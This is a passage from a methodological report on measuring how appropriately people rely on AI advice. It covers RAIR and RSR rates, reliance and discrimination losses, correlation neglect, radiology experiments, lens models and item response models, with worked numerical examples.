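*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately. Ten used RAIR and nine used RSR, but ten took an older approach that compares only the advice with the final decision. This approach counts accepting wrong advice as over-reliance even if the person had already reached the same wrong answer unaided.

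The choice of approach can change the result greatly. In Team C, the advice is wrong in 26% of cases, and both the advice and the final decision are wrong in 23%. The older approach therefore puts over-reliance on wrong advice at 88%. The narrower approach counts only cases where the person was right before seeing the wrong advice, and puts it at 25%. The higher figure mostly reflects how hard the cases are, so a manager who relied on it might order training against blind trust for a team that shows little of it.

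But leaving out cases where the advice agrees with the first judgement can hide harm. Advice that confirms a wrong judgement may stop a doubtful radiologist from taking another look or consulting a colleague. Because the final answer stays the same, this harm affects neither rate. Asking for a confidence rating before and after the advice, as Schemmer and colleagues did, can reveal some of it.

### Few cases qualify

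Because each rate uses only one kind of disagreement, it can be based on far fewer cases than the whole study. Suppose a radiologist reads 250 scans under Team C's conditions. The radiologist will be right at first and the AI wrong in only about ten of them. If the radiologist keeps seven of these ten judgements, RSR is 70%, but the 95% exact interval runs from roughly 35% to 93%. The radiologist could therefore be someone who usually gives in to wrong advice or someone who almost never does. If the radiologist kept 70 out of 100 such judgements, the interval would narrow to between 60% and 79%, but collecting those 100 cases would take about 2,500 scans.

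Better teams make fewer errors, which leaves even fewer cases to study. This is one reason researchers pick cases that the AI gets wrong. Even then, the numbers are small. In the hotel-review experiment, participants received eight right and eight wrong pieces of advice, and their initial judgements were right about 55% of the time, so a typical participant would have had around four cases for each rate. Von Felten and colleagues had each participant judge 120 patients, partly because so many trials would not count. One analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) had 206 disagreements from 27 participants, fewer than eight per person, even before dividing them by who was right.

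Pooling everyone's cases helps, but 100 cases from five people provide less information about people in general than 100 cases from 50 people, because each person's judgements tend to follow habits. An uncertainty interval that ignores this will be too narrow. Averaging one rate per person gives somebody with a single qualifying case as much weight as somebody with eight, and leaves out anybody with none. Publishing the number of qualifying cases for each person lets readers see how much data a rate is based on.

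RAIR also covers different cases for different people, because it includes only those that each person initially got wrong. For a beginner, these include easy cases, where the AI's answer may look obviously right. An expert's few errors are more likely to be subtle, and the expert may be more confident in those answers. In the 2026 analysis, people who were more confident in their initial answer had lower odds of adopting the AI's (odds ratio 0.58). An expert can therefore have a lower RAIR than a beginner without being worse at judging advice. Comparing the two on the same cases, with similar initial confidence, would be fairer.

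### Does asking for an initial judgement change the decision?

Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments asked for a decision before showing the advice, but many real systems show the advice from the start. If committing to an answer makes people more attached to it, people in these experiments behave differently from users of those systems. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suspect it contributed to the low RAIR they measured.

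In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of giving AI advice to 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present in each image. Eleven saw the AI's assessments together with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the assessments and could revise it.

| | Advice shown with the image | Advice shown after a provisional diagnosis |
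|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |

*Only findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least.

Radiologists who saw the advice immediately agreed with the AI more often (p = 0.04). They did somewhat better when it was right and somewhat worse when it was wrong, so the overall scores barely differed. The last two rows are uncertain, especially the four-point difference, which is no larger than the standard error of one of the two figures. Overall accuracy is also not very informative here, because only 7% of the possible findings were present and a radiologist who reported no findings would have scored 93%.

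Radiologists who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice rarely changed it. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. The AI seemed to have more influence on the group that saw its advice with the image. When it flagged a finding, 71% of that group's diagnoses included the finding, compared with 65% in the group that decided first. A company that looked only at the revision rate might therefore underestimate how much the AI would influence staff who saw its advice with the image.

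Asking radiologists for their own diagnosis first did not noticeably slow them down, but it made them less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The order made less difference for findings critical to the animal's health. For non-critical findings, how often radiologists followed the AI's flags differed by 11 points between the two orders (76% against 65%). For critical ones, the difference was only two points, perhaps because radiologists examined these more carefully regardless of the AI's output.

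Other experiments had broadly similar results, but the size of the effect varied. Fogliato and colleagues cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people followed wrong advice less often if they had decided first. Green and Chen found that deciding first improved predictions slightly, while an earlier experiment by Fogliato's own group found no difference. Those participants were not experts. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises research in which experts used an AI less after deciding first, even when it was more accurate than they were.

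*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with doctors, compared using an AI system as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Doctors' diagnostic scores were higher than those of doctors using conventional resources by 9.9 percentage points when the AI went first and 6.8 points when it went second. The 3.0-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (p = 0.22).

On this evidence, making an initial judgement probably makes people less willing to follow advice, whether good or bad. An experiment that asks for one will therefore tend to overstate RSR and understate RAIR for a system that shows its advice immediately. These two effects may largely cancel out in the joint score, so similar scores under both procedures do not prove that asking for an initial judgement left reliance unchanged.

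### Designs that reduce the problem

The most direct check is to randomly assign people to see the advice either immediately or after making an initial judgement, then compare the two groups' final decisions separately for right and wrong advice. If the groups decide similarly whether the advice is right or wrong, the measured rates probably apply to ordinary use. If they differ, the comparison shows whether the rates are too high or too low. A hospital whose radiologists will always record their own reading first does not need this check, because the experiment already matches its practice.

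Researchers can also avoid asking the people who receive advice. Schemmer and colleagues suggest building a model of unaided human judgement from cases that people solved without AI, and using its predictions as the missing initial judgements. A simpler version gives the same cases to a separate, randomly chosen group with no AI. In a yes-or-no task, and on the assumption that agreement never changes a decision, the two rates then follow from averages:

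RSR = accuracy with wrong advice ÷ accuracy alone on those cases

RAIR = (accuracy with right advice − accuracy alone on those cases) ÷ (1 − accuracy alone on those cases)

Suppose people working alone are right 60% of the time, both in cases the AI gets right and in cases it gets wrong. If people who see wrong advice are right 45% of the time, RSR is 0.75. If those who see right advice are right 80% of the time, RAIR is 0.50. These are estimates for the group and don't show who changed their mind. They also don't show whether a person formed a view and then abandoned it, or saw the advice and never looked closely at the image.

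A comparison group without AI also solves the problem that advice on earlier cases can influence initial judgements on later ones. In the dengue experiment, initial guesses of dengue became more common over time with the biased AI and less common with the balanced one. The participants were learning from the AI's advice, so their later initial judgements no longer showed how they would have decided without it. RSR and RAIR count a mistake learned this way as the human's own. Comparing these judgements with those of people who worked through the same cases in the same order without AI would show how far they had drifted.

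## Splitting lost performance into information, reliance and discrimination

When a team scores lower than its AI would alone, its members seem to follow the AI too rarely, because always following it would have given a better result. But researchers often find that most of such a team's errors came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that its members follow the AI too often. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traces this contradiction to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is to accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. People can't reliably do that without hindsight. They can only judge how likely the AI is to be right in a given kind of case, so the paper compares the team with someone who judges that likelihood perfectly.

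### Four scores and two losses

They imagine a decision-maker who sees the case, the human's initial judgement and the AI's advice, and must choose one of the two answers. Four scores then describe the team:

- The rational baseline (R₀) is the score from always using the same source, whichever is better on average. A team that beats it has achieved synergy.
- The rational benchmark (R) is the best expected score attainable by choosing between the two answers with the information available at the time.
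- The benchmark at the human's own reliance rate (Rₘ) is the best expected score for someone who follows the AI in the same share of disagreements as the human does, but chooses the best cases in which to follow it.
- The observed score (B) is what the team actually achieved.

In symbols, with γ for the share of disagreements in which the final decision follows the AI:

R₀ = max(average score of the human's answers, average score of the AI's answers)

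R = average over all cases of max(expected score of the human's answer, expected score of the AI's answer)

Rₘ = highest expected score of any rule that follows the AI in a share γ of disagreements

The available gain is R − R₀, the most that choosing case by case could add to the better member's score. The two losses are fractions of it:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

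Over-reliance in this framework means accepting advice at a rate above the best one, whatever the outcome of any single case. Guo and colleagues measure the resulting loss in points of score because a wrong rate can be harmless. If the human and the AI are equally likely to be right in every disagreement, all rates give the same result.

### A worked example

Suppose a radiologist and an AI judge whether each of 100 scans shows a tumour. The AI is reliable on ordinary scans but unreliable on scans of patients who have had surgery, and anyone can see which kind a scan is.

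| | Scans | AI right | Radiologist right at first | Advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 60 | 54 | 54 | – |
| Disagreement, ordinary scans | 20 | 18 | 2 | 15 |
| Disagreement, after surgery | 20 | 6 | 14 | 15 |

The AI alone gets 54 + 18 + 6 = 78 scans right and the radiologist alone gets 70, so the baseline is 78. The best policy is to follow the AI on the ordinary scans and the radiologist on the others, which gives 54 + 18 + 14 = 86.

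The radiologist accepted the advice in 30 of the 40 disagreements. The best way to accept 30 pieces of advice is to take all 20 on the ordinary scans and ten on the post-surgery scans. This gives 54 + 18 + 3 + 7 = 82 correct readings, because on the post-surgery scans the ten accepted pieces of advice are right 30% of the time and the ten judgements the radiologist keeps are right 70% of the time.

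The radiologist actually accepted the advice on 15 scans in each group. If, within each group, the advice was as likely to be right when accepted as when rejected, that gives 14 right answers on the ordinary scans and 8 on the others, for a total of 76.

The available gain is 8 points. Reliance loss is (86 − 82) ÷ 8 = 0.50 and discrimination loss is (82 − 76) ÷ 8 = 0.75. The two losses add up to more than 1 because the team did worse than its better member.

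This team shows the contradiction that Guo and colleagues describe. It scored two points below the AI, yet accepting wrong advice caused 12 of its 18 errors in disagreements and rejecting right advice caused only six. The radiologist accepted 75% of contradictory advice, when the best rate was 50%, and was no more likely to accept it on the scans where the AI was reliable. (RAIR is 0.75 and RSR is 0.25, and a sum of 1 is the sign of no discernment.)

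If the radiologist became more sceptical and accepted ten pieces of advice in each group, which is the best overall rate, the score would fall to 74. Accepting all the advice would raise it to 78. The lower rate helps only someone who can tell the two kinds of scan apart. Reliance loss is therefore the gain from correcting the rate once discrimination is perfect, and correcting the rate alone can lower the score. Guo and colleagues concede that in practice, an attempt to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

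The either-right ceiling, which requires hindsight, is 94 for this team, eight points above the benchmark.

### Estimating the losses from an experiment

To explain the calculation, Guo and colleagues describe an imaginary experiment in which 200 people each predict whether 20 defendants will be arrested again. They predict first alone and then with an AI's advice, which produces 4,000 observations. The researcher then proceeds as follows:

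1. Score all the initial judgements and all the AI's advice. The higher average is the baseline.
2. For each combination of case, initial judgement and advice, estimate how likely each answer is to be right and choose the better one. The average score of these choices is the benchmark.
3. For each participant, count how often they followed the AI when it disagreed with them. Rank their cases by the AI's expected advantage and follow the AI from the top of the list until the count is the same. This gives the benchmark at the human's own rate.
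4. Score the final decisions.
5. Repeat the calculation on random samples of the data to see how much the results vary.

The last step draws on individual observations. Drawing whole participants, each with all 20 decisions, would give a more honest picture of the uncertainty.

Step 2 is difficult when every case is unique, as with texts and images. There is then only one AI result for each scan, so the estimate of how often the AI is right on that scan is either 0% or 100%. The calculation picks the right answer whenever the human or the AI gave it, and the benchmark rises to the either-right ceiling. This is overfitting, or treating accidents of the data as patterns. In the worked example, it would raise the benchmark from 86 to 94 and the benchmark at the radiologist's own rate from 82 to 88. The team would seem to have lost 18 points when it had lost ten.

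Guo and colleagues therefore treat this figure as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases and estimate the better answer for each group. They choose the number of groups by testing the estimates on data they had set aside. Groups that are too broad hide real differences between cases. If all 40 disagreements in the example formed one group, the AI would be right in 60% of them, so the best policy would be to always follow it, and the available gain would appear to be zero. When the two bounds are far apart, we can't tell from the data how much of the loss was avoidable.

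### Three experiments reconsidered

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. Their main results use the upper bound, but they report that grouping the cases led to the same conclusions.

Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with varying amounts of help from an AI. They concluded that when the AI gave people more information, they performed better and trusted it more, meaning they accepted more of its answers. The reanalysis covers the five conditions in which people saw the AI's answer. In all five, the AI alone beat the team, and it would still have done so if people had followed it just as often but in the best possible cases. The benchmark was barely higher than the AI's score, so people had very little to add and there was almost no room for synergy in any condition.

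The reanalysis also suggests why telling people the AI's accuracy worked better than highlighting words in the review. Discrimination loss was smaller when people saw the accuracy figure, while reliance loss was similar. Guo and colleagues think the figure helped people tell where the AI would do better than they would. That is possible, but the figure was the same for every review, so people would have had to combine it with their own sense of how hard each review was. Both losses are also unstable here, because the calculation divides them by a very small available gain.

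Bansal and colleagues chose an AI about as accurate as the participants, who answered multiple-choice questions from an American law school admission test. The teams achieved synergy in every condition, but explaining the AI's answers did not improve the teams' scores. The researchers suspected over-reliance, because explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong.

According to the reanalysis, people followed the AI more often than the best rate, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss was discrimination loss, and the teams had captured only a small part of the available gain. Showing people which kinds of question the AI tends to get wrong would therefore address a larger problem than warning them to trust it less. The size of the remaining gap is less certain than its cause, because the upper bound exaggerates the gap.

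The third experiment is the earlier study by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, which found no clear difference between showing people advice immediately and asking them to predict first. Its participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Guo and colleagues found that the baseline was slightly higher for people who saw the advice immediately, so an equal score was a worse result for them relative to that baseline. Those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought the rate at which they accepted advice closer to the best rate without helping them choose the right cases in which to accept it.

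This third diagnosis is the weakest. The people who saw the advice immediately never made an initial judgement, so the result depends on how well the analysis estimated what they would have said. The paper's appendix repeats the analysis with grouped cases and presents the result as confirmation, but it appears to show a lower reliance loss for the opposite order.

### The value of the AI's information

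In the hotel-review experiment, the available gain was small because people knew little that the AI did not. A team can beat both its members only if each has useful information that the other lacks, and researchers can measure how much of this information there is before asking how well people use it.

In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) train two prediction models to test whether a team left useful information unused. One predicts the outcome from the team's decisions alone, and the other from those decisions plus a further piece of information, such as the patient's history. If the second model leads to much better choices on cases it was not trained on, the history contains something the team did not use. If not, either the history is uninformative or the decisions already reflect it. The same calculation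 can show what an AI's predictions add to people's unaided decisions. In their online experiment, people improved more with an AI that added more to their own judgements.

Amin and colleagues express the effect of AI advice as a difference between two quantities:

benefit of assistance = marginal value of the AI's information − behavioural penalty

The marginal value is the improvement an ideal decision-maker would get from adding the AI's information to the human's. The behavioural penalty is what the team loses because real people do not combine the two ideally. If the penalty exceeds the marginal value, people do worse with the AI than without it.

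The formula is exact for some ways of scoring, including squared error, but does not apply directly to the percentage of correct answers. It also assumes that people working alone make the best use of what they know. If they do not, their measured improvement will exceed the formula's result by the amount of performance they were already losing when working alone.

An AI's marginal value can differ greatly from its value when it works alone. Suppose a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. After one positive result, a patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both results are positive and rely on separate evidence, the chance rises to 83.1%. An equally accurate AI that reads the same X-ray in the same way as the doctor has almost no marginal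 value.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin and colleagues describe the range between these extremes by treating knowledge as a set of separate clues. Information overlap (λ) is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. If the AI uses ten clues and the doctor already has six of them, λ is 0.6.

An ideal decision-maker would allow for the overlap, but the people in the model show correlation neglect and count the six shared clues twice. The other four clues are new to the doctor and still improve the decision. Assistance helps only if this improvement is larger than the harm from double counting.

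The table applies the model to a task such as estimating the size of a tumour, with two-thirds overlap (λ = 0.67). The loss is the average squared error. A source's strength is its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. The human's own evidence and what everyone knows about tumours in general each have a precision of 1.

| | Weak AI (0.3) | AI equal to the human (1.0) | Strong AI (1.3) |
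|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, human alone | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Loss, AI alone | 0.769 | 0.500 | 0.435 |
| Loss, ideal use of both | 0.491 | 0.455 | 0.427 |
| Loss, shared clues counted twice | 0.511 | 0.482 | 0.463 |
| Marginal value of the AI's information | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.073 |
| Behavioural penalty | 0.020 | 0.027 | 0.036 |
| Benefit of assistance | −0.011 | 0.018 | 0.037 |

The columns correspond to the three regimes in the model. With the weak AI, the human does best alone, which Amin and colleagues call impairment. With the middling AI, the team does best (complementarity). With the strong AI, assistance helps the human even more, but the AI does best alone (automation).

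The regimes a team can pass through as its AI improves depend on the overlap. When the overlap is below one half, even a weak AI helps, because most of its clues are new. Above one half, the AI does harm until it passes a certain strength. Above a second threshold, which is 0.75 with the precisions used here, the team is never the best choice, so the human should decide alone until the AI is the stronger of the two, and the AI should decide alone after that.

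Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually outperforms the human-AI team if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. In their model, however, an AI improves by collecting more of the clues it has access to, and these can run out. If a doctor learns something by examining the patient that never enters any record, the AI may reach its limit while the team still performs better. The result also depends on people never learning from experience, and the paper leaves such learning to future work.

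### An experiment with radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested these ideas on 227 professional radiologists who read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray and, depending on the experimental condition, also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI had learned from X-rays alone, so only the radiologists could contribute information from the history. For each possible finding, they gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

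The researchers used three designs because each has a weakness. In the first, 159 radiologists read 15 different patients in each condition, which avoids repetition but doesn't show how a radiologist judges the same patient with and without AI. In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget the earlier ones. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients first without AI and then with it.

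The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a measure of how well predictions separate patients with a finding from those without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A statistical combination of the AI's and the radiologists' predictions scored 0.88, so using both could improve on the AI alone.

When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their probability estimates moved 18.3% closer to the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate. The clinical history reduced their average error by 4.0%. Some of the lost performance was therefore due to missing information, which the history supplied, and some to how the radiologists used information they already had.

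The flat average combines gains and losses. Advice helped when the AI predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, and hurt when its prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who had confidently ruled a finding out, often correctly.

Agarwal and colleagues identified two errors behind this pattern. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight (0.26, against 0.88 for their own evidence). They also treated it as independent of what they had seen in the X-ray. The first error alone cannot explain the harm, because someone who only underweights good evidence still adjusts their judgment in the right direction and gains a little.

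The second error can make people adjust their estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose an AI predicts a 30% chance of a finding that only 10% of patients have. Taken alone, this is a reason for concern. But if a radiologist has seen a shadow that would normally lead the AI to predict 60%, 30% is reassuring. A radiologist who ignores the connection between the shadow and the AI's prediction will become more worried. On average, the radiologists raised their probabilities when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, although ideal use of the evidence would have lowered them.

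The researchers sorted readings by comparing how the AI's prediction would look to someone who treated it as independent of the radiologist's own view with what it actually added to that view. Error is the gap between the radiologist's probability and the correct answer (0 or 1).

| The AI's prediction, if treated as independent | Share of readings | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Points the right way, no more strongly than it should | 25.1% | −0.095 |
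| Points the right way, but too strongly | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Points the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The three changes almost cancel out when weighted by their shares, so the average barely moved. The shares are estimates because the sorting relies on a statistical model of what the radiologists knew.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should read each case for one finding, lung opacities. When a missed diagnosis is harmful enough, the best arrangement involves a radiologist in 51% of cases, and in most of these the radiologist should not see the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

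The "correct answer" in this experiment was the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test. If the AI detected something that all five missed, it would be marked wrong. The five also saw the clinical history, which may account for part of the measured benefit of providing that history. The main results held when the researchers kept only cases with a clear expert verdict, and when they defined the correct answer in other ways. But the AI came from research published in 2019, and Agarwal and colleagues do not claim that their results apply to generative AI.

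The experiment supports the claim that people count shared evidence twice, but not the particular thresholds in Amin and colleagues' model. They cite an earlier version of the experiment as a reason for building the model. People in the experiment also gave the AI too little weight, an error that the model leaves out.

### Trust and overlap together

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the researchers behind the earlier model, includes both errors. Trust is the weight that people give the AI's evidence, and awareness is how fully they allow for overlap. Kong and colleagues link poor trust to reliance loss and poor awareness to discrimination loss, which would give each loss a psychological cause.

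The two errors can offset each other. Someone who counts shared evidence twice does less damage if they also give the AI too little weight, so raising their trust to the "right" level can make their decisions worse. In the worked example above, too, correcting one fault helps only if the other is small.

Kong and colleagues tested the model on data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, both now old models. Assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, although people gave the AI only about 29% of its proper weight. The researchers estimated that correcting this would add about 2.6 points for people using GPT-4o and almost nothing for those using Llama. Even then, GPT-4o alone would have been more accurate than the people using it.

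The data provide good evidence about trust but little about awareness, because people and the AI shared too few clues for double counting to matter much. The proposed cause of discrimination loss is therefore largely untested in this setting. People can also choose the wrong cases for other reasons, such as haste or a mistaken idea of what the AI is good at.

### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

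All these methods compare people with someone who knows how reliable each source is in every kind of case. Guo and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that this benchmark is a limit on what any strategy could achieve with the same information, and that it does not assume people reason ideally. This is their response to the concern that it may seem unfair to call the difference a loss, since no real radiologist has that knowledge.

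This defence works if the researchers have recorded all the information that people used. A yes-or-no initial judgement does not show how sure the radiologist was, and a file does not show that the patient was struggling for breath. A team that uses such knowledge can beat a benchmark that leaves it out, and the team's discrimination loss will look smaller than it is. The benchmark already allows for errors that are unavoidable because the outcome is unpredictable.

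Even a correct benchmark does not show how much of the gap a hospital could close. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) notes as a limitation that it measures the improvement an ideal decision-maker could achieve. People may need many cases with feedback before they learn where an AI fails, and some patterns may be too subtle to learn. A large discrimination loss is a reason to try training or a better display, but a trial is needed to find out whether either works.

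Guo and colleagues acknowledge further limits in their original paper. The framework allows only two choices, the human's answer or the AI's, so it does not suit tasks such as estimating a price, where people may settle on something in between. It also assumes that people form their own view before considering the advice. If they ignore the AI or copy it without thinking, the measured rate of reliance does not describe a real choice between two opinions.

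Discrimination loss can arise because people misjudge how likely the AI is to be right or how likely they are to be right themselves. People who misjudge the AI need better information about it, while those who misjudge themselves need feedback on their own accuracy. The framework does not separate these two causes, but a researcher could begin to do so by asking participants to estimate both probabilities for each case and checking the estimates against the results.

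## Measuring the part played by the environment

In the worked example, reliance loss and discrimination loss account for 10 of the 24 scans that the team got wrong. The team would have got the other 14 wrong even if it had made the best possible use of both answers. A better radiologist or a better AI might have got some of those 14 right. The rest may be due to the environment. The scan may not show the tumour, the case may be unusually hard, chance may decide which of two similar patients falls ill, or the recorded diagnosis may be wrong. The hospital may also never have said which mistakes matter most.

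### Missing information and chance

If a patient has a disease with probability p, the best yes-or-no answer is the more likely one, which is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. The average of this probability over all cases is the highest accuracy anyone can expect with the information available.

Suppose 100 patients have scans that each suggest a 60% chance of cancer. A team that always answers "cancer" will be right about 60 times, and no other policy would do better. Now suppose a blood test could divide them into 50 patients with a 90% chance and 50 with a 30% chance. Answering "cancer" for the first group and "no cancer" for the second would be right about 45 + 35 = 80 times. The lack of a blood test therefore accounts for 20 of the team's 40 errors. The other 20 may be due to chance or to the lack of some further, unknown test. The results look the same in either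 case, so "chance" here only means whatever the recorded information cannot predict. Experiments that supply extra information can reduce the number of errors attributed to chance.

Test conditions can also hide a lack of information. Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* gives an older example, the PeopleLens, smart glasses that tell blind children who is around them. The developers combined a model that locates people in an image with a face recogniser that had achieved over 90% accuracy in earlier tests. On realistic images, in which people did not always face the camera, the combined system recognised only 10% of them. A newer recogniser would do better, but it would still have little information when a face is turned away. Microsoft attributes the poor result to both the combination of the two models and the scenes, but does not report how much each contributed. Running the face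 recogniser alone on the same images would have helped to separate the two effects.

The 10% also does not account for what the child can do. If the glasses fail to identify someone because the camera is pointing at that person's chest, the child can look up and give the system a better view. Microsoft therefore worried less about missed identifications than about false ones, especially of people who had already left, which confused users. A test on recorded images will count some failures that the child would have corrected by looking up.

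### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judgement to looking at the world through a lens made of imperfect cues. For example, a doctor cannot measure a tumour before surgery but can estimate its size from cues such as the width of a shadow and the sharpness of its edge. Later researchers turned this idea into an equation that separates the effects of an unpredictable environment from those of poor judgement.

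To use the equation, a researcher collects many of the doctor's estimates along with the true sizes found at surgery, then fits two linear models, which are weighted sums of the cues. One predicts the true size and the other predicts the doctor's estimate. The equation is

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

All five terms are correlations, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none:

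- Achievement (rₐ) is the correlation between the doctor's estimates and the true sizes.
- Environmental predictability (Rₑ) is the correlation between the true sizes and the linear model's predictions of them. It is low when the cues reveal little.
- Consistency (Rₛ), which researchers also call cognitive control, is the correlation between the doctor's estimates and the linear model's predictions of those estimates. It is low when the doctor weights the same cues differently from one case to the next.
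- Knowledge (G) is the correlation between the two models' predictions. It is 1 when the doctor gives the cues the right relative weights.
- Unmodelled knowledge (C) is the correlation between the parts of the true sizes and of the estimates that the two models leave unexplained. It is positive when the doctor notices something useful that the weighted sums do not capture.

If C is 0, only the first half of the equation remains. The same achievement can then have quite different causes:

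| | Unpredictable environment | Wrongly weighted evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental predictability (Rₑ) | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Knowledge (G) | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Consistency (Rₛ) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Achievement (rₐ) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Achievement with perfect weights | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Achievement with cues that predict perfectly | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Achievement with perfect consistency | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Teaching the doctor to weight the cues better would not help in the unpredictable environment, because the weights are already right. Better imaging would help there, provided the doctor used the new cues as well as the old ones. Where the doctor weights the cues wrongly, better imaging would waste money, because the existing cues already predict the size perfectly.

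This diagnosis depends on weighted sums describing the cues' effects well. Suppose a dense patch in one breast is suspicious, but matching patches in both breasts are harmless. If all four combinations of left and right are equally common, neither side on its own predicts cancer, and the linear model puts environmental predictability, Rₑ, at 0. A radiologist who compares the two sides will still be right every time. Achievement is then 1, and the equation attributes all of it to C, which is also 1. Someone who looked only at Rₑ would wrongly conclude that nobody could predict the outcome, because the researcher left out the difference between the two sides as a cue.

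Rₑ also leaves out cues that nobody recorded, such as how ill the patient looked. Achievement is a correlation, so it does not detect constant errors. A doctor who overestimates every tumour by exactly one centimetre has a perfect achievement of 1, though the error could lead to the wrong operation.

For a human-AI team, a researcher can apply the equation separately to the initial judgements, the AI's advice and the final decisions. If the human and the AI have the same cues, environmental predictability is the same for all three, so any difference in achievement must come from the other terms. *Human–Automated Judgment Learning* (Bass and Pritchett, 2009) extended this kind of analysis to people working with automated judges. Its method measures each person's own achievement, how people interact with the machine and how well they understand it.

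Besides consistency and knowledge, Bass and Pritchett examine causes that concern the relationship between the two judges, the person and the machine. Conflict is the disagreement between them, while compromise and adaptation describe how the person responds to that disagreement. Bass and Pritchett also compare how similar the two judges' answers are with how similar the person assumes they are. A person who wrongly assumes that the machine judges as they do may see no need to check its advice. The environment cannot explain that mistake, even if the mistake produces the same joint score as a blurred image.

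### Estimating how hard each case is

A lens model needs a list of cues, which is difficult to write for a photograph or an exam question. Item response models, which are common in educational testing, can do without one. They use only right and wrong answers from many people on overlapping sets of cases, and estimate the difficulty of every case along with the skill of every person. *Do great minds think alike?* (2024), by Gor, Daumé and colleagues, gives the simplest version:

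probability of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(skill − difficulty))

When skill equals difficulty, the person has a 50% chance of being right. The chance is 73% if skill is one unit higher than difficulty and 27% if it is one unit lower. A radiologist with a skill of 1 would get 73% of scans right at a hospital where every scan had a difficulty of 0, and 50% where every scan had a difficulty of 1. The 23-point drop is entirely due to the cases, because the radiologist's skill is the same at both hospitals.

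The model treats a scan as hard if people who do well on other scans often get it wrong. This could help with the invented team that scored 76% and whose two members were both wrong in 22% of cases. If skilled readers elsewhere usually get those scans right, the scans contain the necessary information, and the hospital should look for a better reader before buying a better scanner.

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, used an item response model to study 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI. The model estimates each person's ability alone and their ability with AI separately, adjusting for problem difficulty. Without this adjustment, people who got harder problems when they had AI would seem to gain less from it than they did.

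GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but in this report they count as augmentation. AI helped most on difficult problems. People with more ability still did best overall, while those with less ability gained most.

Ability to work with AI was distinct from ability to work alone. People who were better at inferring what others know and think did better with AI, but not when working alone. General intelligence is therefore an unlikely explanation for their advantage. But this is a correlation, so something that accompanies the skill, such as clear writing, might be the real cause.

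*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) notes that comparing people with and without AI cannot show whether the AI added to the person's contribution, replaced it, or combined with it to produce something neither could have supplied. The paper proposes dividing the information about the outcome into what only the human provides, what only the AI provides, what both provide, and what is available only from the two together. It interprets the gain that solo abilities do not explain in Riedl and Weidmann's model as information available only from the two together. But this gain can also come from the environment. If everyone uses the same chat window and has the same time limit, an awkward window or a short limit will make people look worse at working with AI. Adjusting for problem difficulty does not correct for this.

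### Why difficulty depends on who is being tested

The item response formula contains only the difference between skill and difficulty, so its predictions would stay the same if every radiologist became one unit better and every scan one unit harder. When two hospitals have no scans or radiologists in common, a lower score at one of them can therefore mean harder scans or weaker radiologists, and the model provides no way to determine which. Having radiologists at both hospitals read some of the same scans solves this problem.

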